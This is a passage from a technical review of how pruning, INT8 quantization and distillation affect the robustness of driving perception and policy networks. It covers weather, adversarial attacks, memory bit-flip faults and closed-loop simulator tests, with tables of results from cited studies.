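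With a standard PTQ method, PETR's mAP on nuScenes fell from 31.4 to 20.7, and its average position error grew from 0.84 to 1.08 m. StreamPETR, which also uses earlier frames, fell from 49.5 to 18.7 mAP. Yu and colleagues redesigned the position encoding and moved the rounding to a later point in the attention calculation. The redesigned StreamPETR scored 50.5 before quantization and 50.1 after, with almost no change in position error. But the redesign requires retraining, so a team has to test both a new reference model and its INT8 version. The main results contain no breakdown by class, distance or weather.

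### INT8 lidar detectors

PointPillars is a lidar detector that sorts points into vertical columns and processes them like an image. Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma (2026) quantized it and published its average precision by class in *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT*. The table shows results on KITTI for objects of moderate difficulty.

| Version | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
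|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 78.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 |
| INT8 PTQ | 37.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| INT8 QAT | 72.3 | 56.8 | 45.6 |
| INT8 PTQ, first layer in FP16 | 74.7 | 61.5 | 47.9 |
| INT8 PTQ, three layers in FP16 | 77.5 | 63.8 | 50.2 |

Plain post-training quantization halved the score for cars, and the detector detected almost no cyclists or pedestrians. Keeping only the first layer in FP16 recovered most of the loss, because that layer receives the raw lidar values, which have a wide range and extreme outliers. Fuengfusin and colleagues found the sensitive layers by quantizing one layer at a time and measuring the drop in mAP. A team could run the same search with the pedestrian score instead of mAP.

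KITTI grades objects as easy, moderate or hard, and hard ones tend to be smaller or more hidden, so results for the hard group give a rough indication of what happens to distant objects. With three layers in FP16, detection scores for cars fell by 0.3 points in the easy group, 1.0 in the moderate group and 2.6 in the hard group. Scores for pedestrians fell by at most 0.5 points in any group. The mean over the three classes at moderate difficulty fell by only 0.8 points, which does not reflect the larger loss for hard-to-see cars. Plain FP16 lost almost nothing in any group and ran equally fast on a Jetson Orin board, so there is little reason to choose the three-layer version on that chip.

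Surprisingly, calibrating with four lidar frames gave an mAP 23.8 points higher than calibrating with 4,096. The larger set contained more outliers, which widened the range and made rounding coarser. But a narrow range clips more values, and four frames cannot represent rain, snow and spray. Fuengfusin and colleagues argue that the method remains robust in high-risk scenarios, because mAP changed with the number of frames in almost the same way for easy, moderate and hard objects. That correlation does not show that the losses were equally large, and the difficulty levels do not measure weather. Deliberately clipping outliers, as described earlier, would let a team calibrate with varied frames without making rounding coarser.

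### Distillation and bad weather

The most detailed recent weather results for distillation come from a method that does not shrink the network. *RayD3D* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) trained camera detectors to imitate a lidar detector, which measures distance more accurately and is needed only during training. The method compares the features of teacher and student along the line from the camera to each object, since an error in estimated distance moves the object along that line.

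They tested the students on RoboBEV, which adds eight disturbances to nuScenes images. They measured performance with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. For the detector BEVDet, distillation raised the score on clean images from 37.4 to 41.9. The published ratios imply that it also raised the score from 24.3 to 27.8 in fog, from 10.9 to 12.4 in low light and from 6.1 to 10.0 in snow. The student still lost about three quarters of its clean score in snow.

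Training on disturbed images helped much more. Without distillation, BEVDet kept 16% of its clean score in snow after training on clean images and 81% after training with the same eight types of disturbance. Adding distillation raised this to 91%. The test is easier than real driving because the simulated snow in training resembled that in the test.

Gains on clean data do not always carry over to bad conditions. UniDistill, an earlier method in the same comparison, raised BEVDet's clean score by 1.9 points but its average under disturbance by only about 0.4. Ding and colleagues give no results by class or distance. They also kept the student networks at their original size, so they did not test whether a smaller student would retain the gains.

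### Which breakdowns exist

The table lists the breakdowns in the main results of each study.

| Study | By class | By distance | By condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygert and Czyżewski, pruning | Eight classes | None | Noise, blur, weather, digital faults, night |
| Wang and colleagues, pruning and distillation | None | None | Example pictures only |
| Fingscheidt and colleagues, pruning and INT8 | None | None | Noise and blur as one average |
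| Karimov and colleagues, INT8 | None | None | Noise, blur and mixed degradation |
| Yu and colleagues, INT8 | None | None | None |
| Fuengfusin and colleagues, INT8 | Three classes | KITTI difficulty only | None |
| Ding and colleagues, distillation without compression | None | None | Eight disturbances |

None of these studies reports misses by distance in metres. The night test on EuroCity Persons comes closest to a pedestrian KPI, but it combines near and distant people in one score.

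In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained several types of detector only on clear daytime scenes, tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and reported results by class. Performance fell by up to 62.9% at night. Buses were the most sensitive class, and cars were among the most stable. None of the detectors was a compressed version of another, but a team could test compression better by running the same test on a reference model and its compressed versions and also reporting results by distance band.

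Such a test needs enough examples in each group. If misses among 100 pedestrians within 25 m in fog rise from 5 to 10 after compression, the difference could easily be chance. The same doubling among 1,000 pedestrians, from 50 to 100, would be convincing. The pedestrians should also come from many different scenes, because 100 consecutive frames of one person are not 100 independent tests.

Compression can also disrupt tracking across video frames, which single-frame scores do not measure. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) quantized part of a network that follows people and objects through a warehouse. An overall tracking score rose from 47.0% to 47.8%, but the average time the system followed a person without interruption fell from 60.0 to 12.3 seconds. If the same happened in a car, the planner would keep losing the movement history of a pedestrian the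 detector still finds in most frames.

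## Tests with adversarial attacks and memory faults

An adversarial attack alters the input image, while a fault-injection test flips bits in the stored weights, as radiation or a failing memory cell might. Quantization to INT8 does little to stop adversarial attacks, but it sharply limits how much a flipped bit can change a weight.

### Measuring robustness to attacks

In most tests, the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. For small images, ε is often 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps), a change people barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within this limit. Researchers cannot try every change, so they run an attack and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

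The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

x(t+1) = Proj(x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))))

∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, so each step changes every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss. Proj moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

Quantization can disable this attack without making the network safer. Because rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, ∇L is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. The network then seems robust, although a change of 8/255 still moves an 8-bit pixel by eight steps. Researchers call this gradient masking. They can expose it by attacking with the straight-through estimator used in QAT, by using an attack that needs no gradients, or by computing the attack on the FP32 reference model and applying the resulting image to the compressed network.

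### Why the early studies conflict

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviewed the early experiments and found contradictory results. Galloway and colleagues (2017) reported that networks whose weights and activations were only +1 or −1 resisted certain attacks slightly better than full-precision ones. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found that ordinary quantization of activations made networks less robust.

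Both results are plausible, because rounding can either remove a small change or enlarge it. If an activation is 0.30 quantization steps and an attack adds 0.04 steps, it still rounds to 0. If the activation is 0.48 steps, the same attack makes it round to 1 instead of 0, which enlarges the change 25 times. Attackers look for inputs that cause this enlargement, and later layers can enlarge the change again. Lin, Gan and Han added a training penalty that limits how much each layer can enlarge a difference. Their quantized networks then withstood attacks better than the full-precision ones.

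The pruning studies disagree partly because they used different attacks. An unpublished 2018 paper by Wang et al. (not the team that compressed RMT-PPAD) found that pruned networks were less robust than the originals against two simpler attacks, and that PGD defeated both kinds of network. Guo and colleagues (2018) and Jordao and Pedrini (2021) found that pruning improved robustness, though only up to a limit in Guo's study. Neither team used PGD. Pavlitska and colleagues also point to retraining as a reason for the disagreement; both studies that found a benefit included it.

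Wang et al. (2018) found that robustness fell before clean accuracy as pruning increased, so a team that measures only accuracy will miss the initial loss of robustness. Ye et al. (2019) combined pruning with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Robustness held up best when they removed individual weights and worst when they removed filters, which is the kind of pruning most car chips need.

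### Ordinary fine-tuning can erase robustness

In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) compressed networks and then fine-tuned them on either clean or attacked images. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent.

| First training and compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
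|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 80% filter pruning | 86.7 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 0.0 | 82.0 / 57.0 |
| Ordinary, INT8 | 88.2 / 0.1 | 90.8 / 0.0 | 84.2 / 60.0 |
| Adversarial, 80% filter pruning | 75.0 / 35.3 | 89.3 / 3.3 | 83.2 / 57.1 |
| Adversarial, INT8 | 85.6 / 58.1 | 90.8 / 4.0 | 84.3 / 57.2 |

After INT8 conversion, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 58.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning then cut this to 4.0% while raising clean accuracy by 5 points, so testing only on clean images would have missed the loss. Fingscheidt and colleagues saw a similar loss under noise and blur. Teams that fine-tune after every compression step therefore have to include attacked images each time to preserve adversarial robustness.

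Three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on a compressed network took about 10 minutes on CIFAR-10, against 118 minutes for full adversarial training. Thorsteinsson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings compressed networks close to the robustness of fully adversarially trained ones, but some of those reference networks were weak. In a larger test with a stronger attack, AutoAttack, a fully adversarially trained Wide ResNet reached a robust accuracy of only 19.99% on CIFAR-10 and 0.36% on Tiny ImageNet. The INT8 versions reached 20.77% and 0.41%. The Tiny ImageNet baseline is too low for matching it to mean much, and the researchers acknowledge that their adversarial training on that dataset was suboptimal.

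After adversarial fine-tuning, an INT8 classifier for pictures of clothing scored 84.93% both on clean images and under attack, which may be an example of gradient masking. The identical scores are either a misprint or a sign that the attack had no effect. The two parts of AutoAttack used in the larger tests also rely on gradients, whereas the full version includes an attack that does not.

### Certified robustness after compression

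A certificate proves that no attack within ε can change the network's answer, so it does not depend on the strength of any particular attack. To find this proof, a program called a verifier calculates limits on the class scores for all permitted changes to an image. For example, if a pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is −2, the product is between −1.2 and −0.8. The verifier carries such ranges through all the layers. The proof succeeds if the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof.

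Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, present a training method, CACTUS, meant to preserve certified accuracy through compression. Each training step uses the full network and a compressed version of it, and minimizes the average over the two of

λ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) · (certified loss)

The certified loss is based on calculated ranges like those above. To prepare for pruning, the software makes the compressed version by removing a randomly chosen share of the network's weights. To prepare for quantization, it instead looks for the most harmful change to the weights that moves each one by at most η. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so if the step is no larger than 2η, the loss under the most harmful change is at least as high as the loss of the quantized network.

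In practice the software finds only an approximate worst case, and the proof covers rounded weights but not rounded activations. Any guarantee about the finished network therefore comes from running the verifier after compression, not from training, and it holds only for the images tested.

The table compares CACTUS with SABR, a certified training method that does not account for compression. The network has seven layers and classifies CIFAR-10 images. All figures are percentages. In the pruned versions, structured pruning removed 70% of the network.

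| Training and version | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, uncompressed | 79.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| SABR, INT8 | 68.3 | 17.9 | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| SABR, pruned | 71.6 | 54.9 | 46.2 | 22.4 |
| CACTUS for quantization, uncompressed | 75.8 | 60.7 | 51.3 | 32.7 |
| CACTUS for quantization, INT8 | 71.2 | 58.3 | 49.4 | 28.8 |
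| CACTUS for pruning, uncompressed | 78.3 | 61.9 | 52.0 | 34.8 |
| CACTUS for pruning, pruned | 76.4 | 61.6 | 50.8 | 30.4 |

A faulty conversion seems a more likely cause of SABR's collapse in INT8 than real sensitivity to rounding. Even FP16 lowered SABR's clean accuracy from 79.2% to 67.2% and halved its certified accuracy, although FP16 changes weights of this size by at most about 0.0002. In a separate test with ResNet-18, INT8 SABR kept a certified accuracy of 41.2% at ε = 2/255 and CACTUS reached 44.8%. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 4/255, SABR reached 16.5% and CACTUS 17.3%. One to four points is a more believable estimate of CACTUS's gain over SABR in INT8.

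CACTUS also protects a network only against the types of compression it was trained for. When Xu and Singh took the network trained for pruning and quantized it to INT8 instead, its certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell from 34.8% to 21.6%. A network trained for both methods reached 27.5% in INT8 and 31.2% with 70% of its weights pruned.

CACTUS training took 365 to 416 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR, and the uncompressed network lost up to 2.5 points of certified accuracy. Certified training itself reduces accuracy on clean images much more. At ε = 8/255, every network in the table misclassifies about half of them, while ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. Xu and Singh also tested handwritten digits, where INT8 CACTUS networks kept a certified accuracy above 90%, but they did not use driving images or detectors. The certificates would not cover a printed patch on a stop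 sign, because a patch changes a few pixels by much more than 8/255.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

An FP32 number has one sign bit S, eight exponent bits that form an integer E, and 23 mantissa bits that form a fraction M. Its value is

(−1)^S · 2^(E − 127) · (1 + M)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 and M is 0. The highest exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises E to 254. The weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to overwhelm every other signal in its layer.

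In INT8 with a scale of 1/127, the same weight is the integer 64. The highest bit of a signed 8-bit integer is worth −128. If it flips, the integer becomes −64 and the weight changes from about 0.504 to −0.504. A single bit flip can change the weight by at most 128 steps, or about 1 on this scale.

| Format and weight | Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, 0.5 | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
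| FP32, 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP32, 0.5 | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP32, 0.0039 | Exponent bit worth 8 | 1.0 |
| FP32, 1.5 | Highest exponent bit | Not a valid number |
| INT8, 0.504 | Lowest bit | 0.512 |
| INT8, 0.504 | Highest bit | −0.504 |

INT8 activations add a second limit, because the chip clips any value that leaves the quantization range. But these limits don't fully protect the network. An outlier weight of 8 makes the scale, and therefore the damage from a flip, eight times larger. Chips also usually store biases, the constants added to each channel's sum, as 32-bit integers. With the weight scale above and activations between 0 and 6, one step of the bias is about 0.00019, so a flip in the bit worth 2³⁰ shifts the channel's sum by about 200,000.

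### Less redundancy, but fewer bits to hit

Suppose ten filters respond to pedestrians and the next layer averages them. A fault that silences one filter weakens the signal by 10%. If pruning leaves only two of the ten, the same fault halves the signal. But a pruned network occupies less memory, so it has fewer faults.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, measured the first effect on a network that segments driving scenes in hyperspectral images, which record more wavelengths than an ordinary camera does. They pruned filters by L1 norm in two rounds with fine-tuning, accepting a loss of at most 1.5 points in the overlap scores, and then quantized the weights to 8 bits. In simulation, they flipped one bit at a time and compared the output with the fault-free result. They injected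 up to 1,550 flips per layer, which gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

They also tried two alternatives to ReLU, the sigmoid and the simpler hard sigmoid, which keep a layer's outputs between 0 and 1 and so limit the effect of an error. The table gives the average share of pixels whose class changed after a bit flip.

| Activation function | Original, FP32 | Pruned, FP32 | Pruned, INT8 weights |
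|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.21% | 6.16% | 0.76% |
| Sigmoid | 2.55% | 2.87% | 0.14% |
| Hard sigmoid | 2.30% | 3.36% | 0.24% |

Pruning made the average bit flip in the ReLU network almost 50% more harmful, while the weighted overlap score on clean images fell only from 88.54 to 88.48. The sigmoid network lost the least robustness, but it was also the least pruned, so its activation function may not be the reason.

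Pruning cut the ReLU network from 31.14 million parameters to 0.32 million. If flips strike every bit equally often, the pruned network receives 97 times fewer of them. Each flip does more harm, but the total damage per hour falls by a factor of about 65. This estimate is rough because the published averages combine layers of very different sizes. Still, pruning probably reduces the overall risk from faults in weight memory.

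After quantization, only the biases remained sensitive, so the average of 0.76% understates the danger in a few places. Bit flips that had any effect in the ReLU network changed 28% of the pixels on average. Those in the final layer's biases changed about 38%, almost the same as before compression. A large enough flip in a negative bias there stops the network from ever predicting the corresponding class, while one in a positive bias makes it predict that class everywhere. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues suggest duplicating only the critical parameters. The final layer has six biases, so two extra copies of each would take 48 bytes.

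Limiting the activations reduces performance more. In the compressed network, the hard sigmoid lowered the weighted overlap score from 88.37 to 80.72. The chip's accelerator could not compute the ordinary sigmoid, and the version that used it ran at 0.59 frames per second instead of 22.68.

### Thousands of flips at once

Milazzo, Fosson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining and Quantization for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks*, flipped many bits at once. They gave each bit of the weights and biases a fixed probability of flipping, from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, and averaged the results of five repetitions. Most of their tests used the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet or satellite photographs.

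On ImageNet, the INT8 networks stayed close to their fault-free accuracy up to a bit-flip probability of one in 10,000. For ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million 8-bit weights, that is roughly 20,000 flipped bits. At the highest probability, an ordinarily trained INT8 network lost 13.66 points of accuracy. The unprotected 32-bit networks lost accuracy rapidly even at very low fault rates, and at three in 100,000 they did no better than guessing.

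Those 32-bit networks stored each weight as a fixed-point number, not a floating-point one, with 15 bits before the binary point and 16 after it. A bit flip can then add at most 16,384 to a weight instead of multiplying it by 10³⁸. But about half of all flips change the weight by at least 1, whereas most flips in an FP32 weight are harmless. The experiment therefore shows that INT8 tolerates faults well, but it does not measure INT8's advantage over FP32.

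The researchers also pretrained networks without labels (self-supervised learning) before training them on the actual task, and some of these networks withstood faults better. At the highest fault rate, a pretraining method designed for quantization cut the accuracy loss in INT8 from 13.66 to 6.66 points. Quantization itself did more harm after other pretraining methods, lowering ImageNet accuracy by 7 to 10 points before any faults. On one satellite dataset, an ordinarily trained INT8 network reached only 25.52% accuracy without faults, compared with about 99% for the unquantized networks, so stable accuracy under faults would mean little for that network.

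Milazzo and colleagues compare INT8 with activation clipping, which protects a network by setting activations above a learned threshold to zero. Clipping helped the 32-bit networks at higher fault rates, but when no faults were present it lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained ones by about 28% on average. A threshold low enough to stop most faults also removes some genuine signals.

### From a wrong weight to the steering wheel

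A changed pixel or label may not affect the car, because the steering controller can correct a brief error. In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) therefore studied how faults in a network affect the vehicle itself. They tested YOLOP, an uncompressed network that detects objects, drivable area and lane lines. For each of nine scenarios, they flipped the most significant bit of every weight in turn, about 7.94 million flips, and checked three still images each time. The scenarios were a straight road, a winding road and a road with another vehicle changing lanes, each by day, at night and in rain.

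In the still images, the detected lane centre moved by up to 0.04 m on the straight road, 0.50 m on the winding road and 1.30 m with the other vehicle, which is more than the 0.8 m of clearance in the earlier lane example. The researchers then ran the 1,000 most harmful faults from each scenario in a driving simulator, for a total of 9,000 runs of 23 seconds each. With the other vehicle present at night, 66% of these faults raised the peak sideways acceleration to more than 1.5 times the normal value. But the car left its lane only twice by day, three times at night and up to nine times in rain.

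Hegde and colleagues report that 0.2 to 0.9% of the selected faults caused a critical failure. These figures match 1,000 runs for each kind of weather, but there were 3,000, so the share may be only a third as large. The test was also easier because the car drove at only 12 km/h, covering about 77 m per run, and the researchers expect more failures at higher speeds. In a second test, at 60 km/h, an emergency lane-keeping system failed to keep the car in its lane with two of the high-impact faults, but did not fail with any of the low-impact ones.

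The test has two other limits. In FP32, the most significant bit is strictly the sign bit, and flipping it would turn 0.5 into −0.5. If the team flipped that bit and not the highest exponent bit, it left out the most extreme faults. The team also classified 19 layers as resilient because faults there did not move the detected lane centre. Some of those layers serve object detection, so a fault in them could still make the network miss a pedestrian.

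A related master's thesis, *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026), examined all three outputs of YOLOP. Its framework, FIERA, disturbs groups of weights together because one hardware defect can corrupt many neighbouring values. The main tests added random Gaussian noise to a single weight, part of a row, part of a column, a diagonal trail or a dense block. Each row holds all the weights of one filter. FIERA can also flip bits, but the statistical results come from the noise tests.

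Munir ran 385 tests for each pattern, drawn from 204,000 possible combinations. Noise in rows or dense blocks of weights did significantly more damage than noise in single weights. Lane lines were the most sensitive output, while the confidence of detected objects was less affected. A check on detection confidence could therefore miss a fault that has already distorted the lane. The noise was scaled to the normal spread of the weights, so it cannot represent a fault that changes a weight to 10³⁸. It resembles faults in INT8 weights more closely, although the network was not quantized.

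Neither project compared YOLOP with a compressed version. Repeating the simulator runs with an INT8 network would show whether the smaller weight errors also lead to fewer lane departures.

### From flip tests to failure rates

ISO 26262 treats a flipped bit as a random hardware fault, and for the most hazardous functions it sets a target of fewer than 10 failures per billion hours of operation. Engineers call one failure per billion hours 1 FIT (failure in time). A flip test gives only the chance of harm once a flip has happened, so a team has to combine it with the rate of flips:

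failure rate = (number of bits) · (flips per bit and hour) · (share of flips that cause a hazard)

In INT8, YOLOP's 7.94 million weights take up about 64 million bits. If the memory has a fault rate of 100 FIT per million bits, about 6,400 of the weits' bits flip per billion hours. To keep the rate of hazardous flips below 10 FIT, fewer than one flip in 640 may cause a hazard. FP32 uses four times as many bits, so the limit is one in 2,560.

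The sample has to be large enough to test such a limit. If n randomly chosen flips cause no failure, the true share of flips that cause failures is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the share is below one in 640, a team needs about 1,900 tests without a failure, and the FP32 version needs about 7,700. With 385 tests and no failures, the team can only rule out shares above 0.8%.

Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits before the network reads them, so simulations of single flips matter mainly for memory without this protection. Faults in a chip's registers, caches or scheduler can corrupt many values at once or stop the program, and errors from a permanent defect return after the software reloads the weights. Milazzo and colleagues cite experiments on older NVIDIA graphics processors that found around 1,000 FIT for silent errors and interruptions in common programs,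 a hundred times the 10 FIT target.

Software that flips bits in stored weights does not reproduce faults elsewhere in the chip. Hegde and colleagues came closest to real hardware by running YOLOP on a Jetson AGX Xavier board connected to a simulator. Ten faults produced the same number of lane changes on this setup as in simulation alone, but the team still injected them through software. Running the reference model and then the compressed network on the target hardware in a particle beam would include faults in the rest of the chip.

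## Driving tests after each compression step

A detector's mistake on a recorded image does not affect the next image, because the detector did not control the car that recorded them. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs steer a real or simulated car and so change what the camera sees next. An error caused by compression can therefore be harmless in one kind of test and dangerous in the other.

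### Why recorded images and driving can disagree

Suppose compression makes the software misjudge the car's heading by half a degree. On recorded images, this is a small error in every frame. But a car that keeps driving at 36 km/h with this heading error drifts sideways by 9 cm per second and uses up the 0.8 m of clearance in the earlier lane example in about nine seconds. If the software also measures the distance to the lane centre, the controller steers back and the error does little harm.

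*CriticalScenes* (2026), which trains driving networks on generated near-crashes, shows how large the disagreement can be. On fixed image sequences, UniAD's planned position three seconds ahead was 16.77 m from the reference before training and 1.99 m after. In a separate closed-loop test, UniAD collided in 66.7% of runs before training and still collided in 65.2% after. Another network, SparseDrive, planned paths that were slightly further from the reference after training but hit objects less often. A good score can also be meaningless, as in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where one network avoided every collision on recorded scenes because it planned almost no movement.

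Pruning can produce the same disagreement. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) found it with NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, which describes the traffic scene in words and then plans a path. They removed attention heads and channels without fine-tuning and tested each version on 500 recorded clips and 150 simulated scenes. The path error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

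| Version | Parameters removed | Path error on recordings | Driving score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.84 m | 0.750 | 4.0% |
| LLM-Pruner | 24% | 1.45 m | 0.811 | 5.7% |
| MoOP | 24% | 0.95 m | 0.828 | 2.3% |
| MoOP | 30% | 1.24 m | 0.866 | 3.7% |
| Týr-the-Pruner | 30% | 2.05 m | 0.742 | 8.7% |
| Ranked by reasoning alone | 30% | 5.15 m | 0.279 | 14.0% |

MoOP, the team's own method, keeps any part of the network that matters for either reasoning or planning. With 30% of its parameters removed by MoOP, the network had a path error almost 50% above the original's but drove better. Most of that gain must come from getting further along the route, since collisions and off-road runs together fell only from 11% to 8.4%. The version pruned with Týr-the-Pruner had about the same driving score as the original but more than twice its collision rate, which is a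 reason to report collisions separately from the score. A path error of 5 m went with bad driving, but smaller increases did not predict which version would drive better.

### Ten versions of one driving policy

In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) tested how a network drove after each compression step. They used Gym-Duckietown, a simulator of small robot cars on model streets. A YOLO11n detector finds pedestrians and stop signs, and a small MobileNetV3 network estimates the car's position in the lane. Filters combine these measurements over time into 29 numbers, such as the distance to the stop line and the probability that a pedestrian is present. The driving policy, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, converts the 29 numbers into a speed and a turning rate. The team compressed only this policy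 and left the perception networks unchanged.

The five tasks were following the lane on a small loop, following it on a larger loop, and driving the larger loop with crossing pedestrians, with a stop sign, or with both. Each version drove every task with the same eight random seeds, which makes 400 runs in total. A version m passed a task if every check k met two conditions:

q(k, m) is within the fixed limit τ(k)

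q(k, m) is worse than the original's value by no more than δ(k)

Here q is the measured quantity. The second condition catches losses from compression even when a version still meets the fixed limit. The checks covered completed runs, collisions, distance to pedestrians, lane departures, stopping at the line and restarting. The team set all the limits before seeing any results and did not change them afterwards.

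| Version | Units per hidden layer | Format | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 256 | FP32 | Reference |
| Original, then PTQ | 256 | INT8 | All five |
| Pruned | 64 | FP32 | None |
| Pruned, then PTQ | 64 | INT8 | None |
| Pruned, distilled on one task | 64 | FP32 | Both stop-sign tasks |
| Pruned, distilled on one task, then PTQ and QAT | 64 | INT8 | Both stop-sign tasks |
| Pruned, distilled on all tasks | 64 | FP32 | All five |
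| Pruned, distilled on all tasks, then converted | 64 | FP16 | All five |
| Pruned, distilled on all tasks, then PTQ | 64 | INT8 | The three without a stop sign |
| Pruned, distilled on all tasks, then QAT | 64 | INT8 | The three without a stop sign |

The team ranked hidden units by the size of their incoming and outgoing weights plus their bias, then removed three quarters of them in one cut, which reduced the policy from 73,986 parameters to 6,210. The pruned policy completed three of eight runs on each of the two plain lane-following tasks and none with crossing pedestrians. In the task with only a stop sign, it drove over the stop line in every run. These failures are not surprising after such a large single cut with no fine-tuning before the test. The experiment does not show how much pruning the policy could have tolerated.

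### Distillation restores the tasks it covers

The team then distilled the original policy into the pruned one in two ways, using the same loss, optimizer and number of training epochs but different driving situations. One set of situations came from the hardest task, which has both pedestrians and a stop sign. The other contained 62,176 situations from all five tasks.

Distillation on all the tasks restored performance on all five. Distillation on only the hardest task restored performance on just the two with a stop sign, although the hardest task also includes lane following and crossing pedestrians. It made the policy worse on the two plain lane-following tasks, completing none of the runs, while the pruned policy had completed three of eight on each. This may be because inputs such as the distance to the stop line take unfamiliar values when there is no stop sign, much as night images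 are unfamiliar to a student trained only in daylight.

Irfan and colleagues conclude that the choice of distillation data is relevant to safety and that its coverage needs the same justification as the test set's. For a perception network, that means comparing both the distillation images and the test images with the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, weather and speeds in which the driving function is meant to work. The failures on plain lane following show that images of the hardest conditions alone are not enough.

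### INT8 undoes part of the recovery

After distillation on all five tasks, the policy passed them all in FP32. Post-training quantization (PTQ) to INT8 then made it fail both stop-sign tasks. It stopped correctly about 0.2 m before the line but then failed to drive off, and it completed only three of eight runs in the task with just a stop sign.

INT8 with QAT failed the same two tasks in the opposite way, by driving over the stop line. It did so in four of eight runs with only a stop sign and in seven of eight with pedestrians as well. In one of these runs, it commanded a speed of 0.077 m/s, about a fifth of the maximum, while crossing the line. QAT started from the distilled FP32 policy rather than from the PTQ version.

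The first failure probably becomes permanent because the car is stationary. The 29 inputs include the current speed and the last command, which both stay at zero while the car waits, so the policy receives almost the same inputs at every step and keeps commanding zero. In a test on a recording of the original policy, the car would soon move again and the inputs would change, so the same mistake would last only a few steps.

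The failures appeared when the small policy had to handle all five tasks in INT8. INT8 alone is not the cause, because the unpruned policy passed all five tasks after PTQ, and the small policy could still stop and restart in INT8 when the team distilled and trained it only on the hardest task. With 64 units instead of 256, the small policy may have had too little spare capacity to compensate for the rounding errors. Irfan and colleagues point out that a stop requires an abrupt change from driving to waiting and back, whereas lane following tolerates small errors, but they do not claim to have found the mechanism.

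The FP16 version started from the same distilled policy and kept all five tasks. It halved the memory for the weights but took 26% longer per decision on an ordinary x86 test processor. INT8 shortened a decision from 19.4 to 12.9 microseconds, a negligible saving in a car whose computer starts a processing cycle every 100 ms.

Fingscheidt et al. and Thorsteinsson et al. saw the same kind of reversal with robustness training, so a team has to repeat the driving tests after every compression step.

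### More similar actions, worse driving

Comparing each version's actions with the original's on recorded situations would take fewer resources than running driving tests. But the QAT version matched the original more closely than the PTQ version did, so a team relying on this comparison would have chosen the QAT version, which drives through stop lines, over the PTQ version, which waits at them forever. The team would also have rejected the unpruned INT8 policy, which passed every driving task.

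Averages hide brief errors. If a car that should stand still creeps over the stop line at 0.077 m/s for 30 of 2,700 steps, the average speed error over the run is less than 0.001 m/s.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control*, found that quantization usually changes a robot's actions very little but changes them a lot at a few critical moments. They report a similar effect in simulated driving. To find such moments, their software blurs one spot k of the image at a time and measures how much the action π changes:

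S(k) = ½ · |π(image) − π(image blurred at k)|²

It averages S over all spots and gives extra weight in QAT to the 20% of moments with the highest averages. The team applied this to CILRS, a network that steers from camera images, with 4-bit weights and activations. Ordinary PTQ and QAT lowered its success rate in the driving simulator CARLA, while the weighted training restored it to the original network's level. But the method identifies critical moments from changes in the original network's output. If that network doesn't respond to a pedestrian in fog, blurring the pedestrian doesn't change its output, and the moment gets no extra weight.

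### How far the Duckietown results reach

Even before pruning, the policy in the Duckietown study had about 1/600 as many parameters as BEVFormer-tiny, and rounding errors may behave differently in a large network. The simulated car drove at no more than 0.4 m/s. Each version was a single trained network, so repeating the distillation from another random start might change which tasks the network passes.

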